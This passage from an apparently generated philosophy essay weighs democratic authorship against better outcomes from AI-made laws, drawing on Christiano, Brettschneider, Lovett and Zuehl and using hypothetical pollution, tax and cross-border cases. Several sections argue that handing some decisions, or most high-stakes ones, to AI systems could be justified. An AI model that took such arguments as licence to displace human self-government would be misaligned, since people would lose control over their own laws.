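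Suppose, though, that 55% of voters support a party that will abolish elections, and only a voter exam would keep it out of power. The exam would take the vote from some people now, but without it everyone will lose the vote. Walzer's limits forbid both outcomes. Someone willing to give up some authorship now to preserve more over time could choose the exam, but such attempts to save democracy are dangerous. In January 1992 Algeria's army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, and many supporters of the coup said the party would have destroyed democracy. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 100,000 people or more.

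### Setting a threshold

Christiano (2011) defends a threshold in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, although he values democracy for publicly treating people as equals rather than for making them authors. He thinks this equal treatment is valuable in itself, but only under certain conditions. Pleasure may be similar, since it is normally good in itself but perhaps worthless when a sadist enjoys someone's pain. In his view, an assembly's decision has no democratic authority if it knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights, but its other laws have authority even when they are seriously unjust.

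Christiano would not replace even a democracy that keeps violating people's rights without good reason to think the alternative would violate them much less. He cites evidence that strong democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do, but that evidence does not cover AI systems.

His threshold depends on the kind of wrong, not on the amount of harm. Suppose a legislature in a country of 50 million people rejects a limit on air pollution that would save 5,000 lives a year. The decision seems to keep its authority, because everyone had an equal vote and it singles nobody out. But a law that barred one innocent citizen from voting in one election would have no authority.

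If we instead counted deaths and set the threshold at 10,000 a year for each law, three laws that caused 4,000 deaths each would stand, while a single law that caused 12,000 would not. Applying the threshold to a government's whole record would fix this, but the people could then lose their authorship of all the good laws because of one terrible one.

### Trading them off

Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, criticises Christiano's all-or-nothing view and argues that a democratic law keeps some authority even when a court is right to strike it down. In the same way, if you stop to help an accident victim on your way to meet a friend for coffee, you do the right thing but still owe your friend an apology. Brettschneider agrees with the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision to strike down a Texas law against burning the flag, but thinks it would have been better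 still if the legislature had changed the law itself. He would have courts defer to the legislature, even though it may be wrong, when reasonable people disagree about whether an economic policy leaves anyone below a decent minimum.

Christiano replies with the case of a legislature that takes away one citizen's vote in one election. A court should clearly restore the vote. But if every democratic decision has some weight, he asks, how could one person's vote outweigh the decision of a whole legislature? Brettschneider could answer that the other citizens lose almost no authorship when a court strikes down a law about one person.

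It is harder to say what authorship is worth in general. Lechterman writes in *The Perfect Politician* that people have an interest in seeing their society as their own creation, but that the weight of this interest is "unclear" and many might give it up for dramatic reductions in injustice. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, but this does not show how much better the laws would have to be. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people to assume that AI was more accurate, but did not specify by how much.

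Somebody also has to weigh better results against the loss of democratic authorship. An AI system that estimated its own advantage over the legislature would be judging its own case, as would a legislature that decided how much its own authority was worth.

### What Lovett and Zuehl concede

Lovett and Zuehl concede that a gravely unjust society has weighty reasons to adopt the legislative algorithm, and they are talking about existing democracies. They don't say that these reasons would outweigh authorship, so they could still favour a threshold or a trade-off, but they can hardly hold that authorship always takes priority.

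Other parts of their view make the concession more damaging. They are open to the idea that a morally bad life is worse if the person living it is its author, and that self-government can likewise be regrettable when people use it to make objectionable decisions. If so, unjust laws count against the legislature twice, because they increase the algorithm's advantage and reduce the value of authorship. Suppose authorship is worth 40 points and the algorithm's advantage is 30, so the legislature stays. If worse laws doubled the algorithm's advantage to 60 and halved the value of authorship to 20, the algorithm would win by 40 points.

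Persistent minorities have little authorship to lose and often suffer most from unjust laws, so they would gain most from the algorithm. A majority that rejected the algorithm to preserve self-government would be protecting something mainly its own, at the minority's expense.

Lovett and Zuehl's argument therefore counts against AI rule but does not forbid it. Someone who accepted the argument and still opposed AI rule in a very unjust country would need other objections, such as doubt that any real system is close to flawless.

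### From lost income to lost lives

Suppose the legislature's tax schedule reduces growth by 0.1 percentage points a year compared with the AI system's. After ten years, someone who would have earned $50,000 a year earns about $500 less. People often give up more than that to do a job they like or live in a town they chose, so it seems reasonable to give up $500 a year to keep control of the tax system. Under all three ways of comparing the values, the legislature can keep this decision.

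The pollution law is harder to judge. It adds 1 in 10,000 to the average citizen's yearly risk of death, which is close to an American's risk of dying on the roads. People accept risks of this size to live as they like, and they might reasonably accept this one to govern themselves if everyone agreed to it and shared it equally. But air pollution mostly kills people who are old or already ill, and some of them will have voted for the limit. Estlund's point about voting applies because the majority is risking other people's lives as well as its own.

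If authorship is weighed against results, saving 5,000 lives a year would probably justify letting an AI system set the pollution limit. It would not justify letting the system make every other law, since citizens can give up authorship of the laws on one subject and keep it for the rest. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing over most high-stakes decisions to aligned and well-tested AI systems that sometimes change their own priorities in response to moral arguments. Citizens would then not even set the goals, so the benefits would have to be far greater to justify the handover.

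### Mistakes that other people pay for

Suppose a country drops its controls on factory smoke, which saves each citizen $20 a year and kills 2,000 people a year across the border. Lovett and Zuehl remark that deciding California's policies matters more to Californians' autonomy than deciding those of Massachusetts. If authorship is valuable because people's lives should express their own intentions, that value gives citizens no claim to make a mistake that kills people in another country. Walzer's third limit supports the same conclusion.

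Almost every law affects some foreigners, however, and no country could govern itself if any effect abroad took away its right to decide. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* argues that giving everyone affected a vote does little to help individuals or groups govern themselves. Christiano would have governments negotiate on behalf of their citizens without taking unfair advantage of one another. That might help the people downwind if their government is strong enough to insist on fair terms.

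Children can't negotiate, and adults already rule them without giving them a vote. In *What Is Voting For?*, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) would let parents vote on their children's behalf. Even the two critics they answer agree that the present arrangement is wrong. Parents' votes might make legislators pay more attention to children, but the parents would author the resulting laws.

If adults may rule children because they judge better, as Estlund suggests, then the same reason could support rule over children by an AI system that judged far better than adults what children need. Adults could not object that children would lose their authorship of the laws, because children have none. They could object that they want to shape how the next generation grows up, and that wish deserves some weight, but not enough to excuse serious harm. Courts already override parents who refuse a blood transfusion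 that would save their child's life.

People not yet born cannot vote and have no parents to vote for them. John Rawls put equal political liberty ahead of economic gains, even gains for everyone. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* tests this priority with Rawls's own thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. People in that position would care greatly about preventing human extinction, and the paper favours an approach to justice that allows some nondemocratic systems that might minimise the risk. Present voters' wish to write their own laws is a poor reason to let humanity die out. But later generations would also want to govern themselves, and a permanent AI ruler would prevent that.

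AI rule would help people without a vote only if the system took their interests into account. The finance ministry's system is designed to reduce poverty and unemployment at home, so its decisions could disregard 2,000 deaths across the border, just as a selfish electorate's could. A country could instead let its citizens write the laws and have a court, perhaps using an AI system's forecasts, block any law that would gravely harm people who have no vote. Citizens would then lose authorship only over the laws they had the weakest claim to make.
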